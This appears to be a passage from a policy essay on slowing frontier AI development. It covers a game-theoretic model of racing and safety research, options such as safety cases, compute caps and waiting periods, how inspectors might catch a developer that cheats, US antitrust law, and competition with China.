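Suppose the White House accord led every developer to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%. They would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they did the same amount of safety research under a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

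In the model, developers race faster because safety research leaves less danger for a delay to remove. Waiting a month then reduces the risk by less but still gives up just as much of the prize. Developers also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive. At the old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%, but at the new speed it falls only to 66%, so they lose about a quarter of the gain. With larger improvements, they lose up to about a third.

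Gan probably overstates this effect in the first example. Its developers spend 75% of their computing power on capability research and 25% on safety, which leaves none for serving customers, and real companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips. The model also assumes that audits lead to more or better safety research, which they may not. Still, a developer under the accord gains as much from a head start as it did before, so there is little reason to expect audits alone to slow the race.

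### Choosing what to limit

An agreement on speed needs a limit that outsiders can check. The main proposals limit different things.

| Rule | What an inspector has to find out | How a developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | How likely the model is to cause a catastrophe | Find a lenient assessor, or dispute the estimate |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | What each group of chips is working on | Describe capability research as safety research or work for customers |
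| Waiting period | When the developer finished the model and how it has used the model since | Split a large improvement into many small ones |

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or use. Under a rule based on safety cases, outside assessors estimate each model's danger and the government blocks any model that exceeds a set limit. Because the rule limits danger directly, a developer that found a better way to control its models could move faster, so it would have a reason to look for one.

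Nobody can yet measure the danger well, and a developer with a lot of money at stake would argue for the lowest plausible estimate. Lifland thinks such contested judgements are unavoidable for now. He still supports giving the government power to block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks for everyone else.

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without predicting a catastrophe, and the cap works before anyone has built a dangerous model. But research can be hard to separate from other work, because one experiment can serve several purposes. A developer might train a model to write better code for customers and then use it in its own research, or test a safety technique that also makes the model more capable. A cap also slows careful and careless developers equally.

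The group still thinks safety cases have some value. In a worked example that Gan borrows for his model, it judged that a safety-case rule would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. That figure assumes that assessors make reasonable estimates and that the government acts on them, which is a lot to expect while the science is so poor.

Waiting periods are simpler than either, since an inspector mainly needs a date and a record of how the company has used the model. They also target the process that worries Amodei most, in which each model speeds up work on the next. But he would apply them only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and somebody has to decide what that means. If a 10% improvement counts as significant, a developer could make two improvements of 9% and never wait. Covering every small update would prevent this but would require far more checking.

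The limits on capability that Altman and Brockman want would need good tests of what a model can do. Developers normally learn this only after training the model, when they already have something they would like to use. A model can also score badly on a test of an ability it has, for instance because the tester did not find the right way to prompt it.

These rules can work together. Waiting periods would be a sensible first step because companies can adopt them quickly and outsiders can check compliance without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. Slowing down by years would probably also require a cap on research, since a developer waiting to use its newest model can still do research with the old one.

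### Catching a developer that cheats

Suppose A and B agree to be careful, but A secretly speeds up, gaining a month's lead for each month B doesn't notice. When B finds out, the agreement collapses and both skip precautions, so the chance of catastrophe returns to the 10% in the original example. Suppose also that a head start helps as much as it did in the earlier calculation about delays.

With a one-month lead, A has about a 55% chance of winning and expects 49, a little less than the 50 it would get by keeping the agreement. With a three-month lead, its chance is 64% and it expects 57. Ignoring any danger during the secret period, A gains by cheating if it can hide it for more than about five weeks. Yearly inspections would therefore be nearly useless, but inspections every few weeks might be enough.

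Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model. According to Gan's summary, firms may keep racing forever if the danger is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. AI developers can hide a lot, because a new model doesn't require a factory that rivals could photograph, and a company may use the model internally for months before outsiders hear of it.

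Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He calls this the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. He suggests METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as one possible evaluator. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

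Bank supervision can also fail. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its London office, although one of its regulators had about 65 examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners. Evaluators at an AI company could similarly miss a secret project, particularly if it ran on rented computers elsewhere. They would be harder to fool if they could see the company's computing bills and speak privately to any employee.

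The evaluators would also have to share their findings. Gan points out that the White House accord does not require companies to publish their audits, so B would not find out if an audit showed that A was cheating. Evaluators could report whether a company had kept to the agreed limit without revealing how it trains its models. B would have more reason to believe A's evaluators if A neither chose them nor paid them directly.

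An agreement also needs a response to cheating. B can threaten to race again if A cheats, but carrying out the threat makes everyone less safe, including the outsiders. Taking away what A gained would be better. If A had secretly gained a two-month lead, a government could bar it from using its new model for two months, or for longer to make up for the times when nobody catches it. The companies could not easily impose this penalty on one another.

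### Antitrust law

An agreement among competitors to slow down might also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case by promising not to make such agreements. A pact to delay better AI would look similar, although it would be meant to prevent harm, whereas the carmakers' delay prolonged it.

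A good purpose may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, saying that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make much the same argument.

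Developers have more freedom to set standards. Gan notes that under Justice Department guidance, the government doesn't ban joint research and standard-setting outright but weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous abilities would probably be easier to defend than a shared limit on the speed of development, and an agreement on prices would be the hardest to defend. Even the regular meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

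By 20 September, eight days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies can generally copy each other legally, so the consumers will have to show that there was an agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, which does not by itself mean that they agreed to slow down.

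Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that covered limits on speed but not prices, wages or the division of customers. Constantin reports that companies have nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver in Europe, so an American exemption might not protect them everywhere. A law that limited speed directly would avoid much of the problem because developers would not need an agreement. It would also bind companies that refused to sign one and let the government punish cheating. American companies may legally lobby together for such a law even if it would reduce competition.

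### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Sacks and other critics reasonably suspect that the leading developers want to slow down because they are ahead. If everyone works at half speed, a rival two months behind will take four months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader can sell the best product for longer. Under a cap on the percentage of computing power that goes to research, the company with the most chips still does the most research. A developer with a popular product can also use the chips that the cap frees to serve more customers, which a start-up without customers cannot do.

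Amodei and Altman can reply that they have already accepted some delay, though not a long one, without any guarantee from their rivals. That partly answers Sacks's dare. A stronger reply is that outsiders benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe whatever the companies' motives. If a common rule cut that risk by several percentage points, it could be worth having even if it also made Anthropic's shareholders richer, and the government could tax the extra profit.

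A rule that imposed a waiting period on only the most capable models would hold up the leader and let others catch up, which would be fairer to them. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. If the rule later collapsed, the developers would be closer together and the race could be more dangerous than before. Giving laggards a fair chance may therefore conflict with keeping everyone safe, and it would be better for a government to settle that conflict than for the companies that are ahead.

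### Rivals abroad

American developers cannot slow down for long without considering China. If they are six months ahead of a Chinese rival and start working at half speed, they lose a month of their lead every two months. The rival catches up after a year, by which time they have delayed their own work by six months. At any speed, they cannot delay by more than their original lead without falling behind, unless the rival slows down too.

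Berkowitz quotes Amodei making the same point, that the size of American companies' lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. The limit is a little looser than the example suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, by distilling them or copying their methods, and would probably slow down somewhat if American progress did. The United States could also tighten its controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz supports three bills that Amodei recommends for this purpose. He also agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

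The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down only in the United States will not be enough. Lifland argues that learning how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years, even with AI helping the research, and the American lead is much shorter than that. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

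Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. But gaps in the autumn's model rankings suggested that Moonshot was only about six months behind the leader. If that is roughly right, American companies could not safely take even one extra year by themselves, so Amodei needs China's cooperation nearly as much as Lifland does. A pause is riskier than working at half speed because it would use up the lead faster.

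ABC News describes several agreements with China that Amodei has suggested. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree that both countries must test models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

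The comparison is encouraging, but missiles are easier to count than research projects. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a stronger model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would have to go inside, and each government would worry about what else they might learn. So far, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
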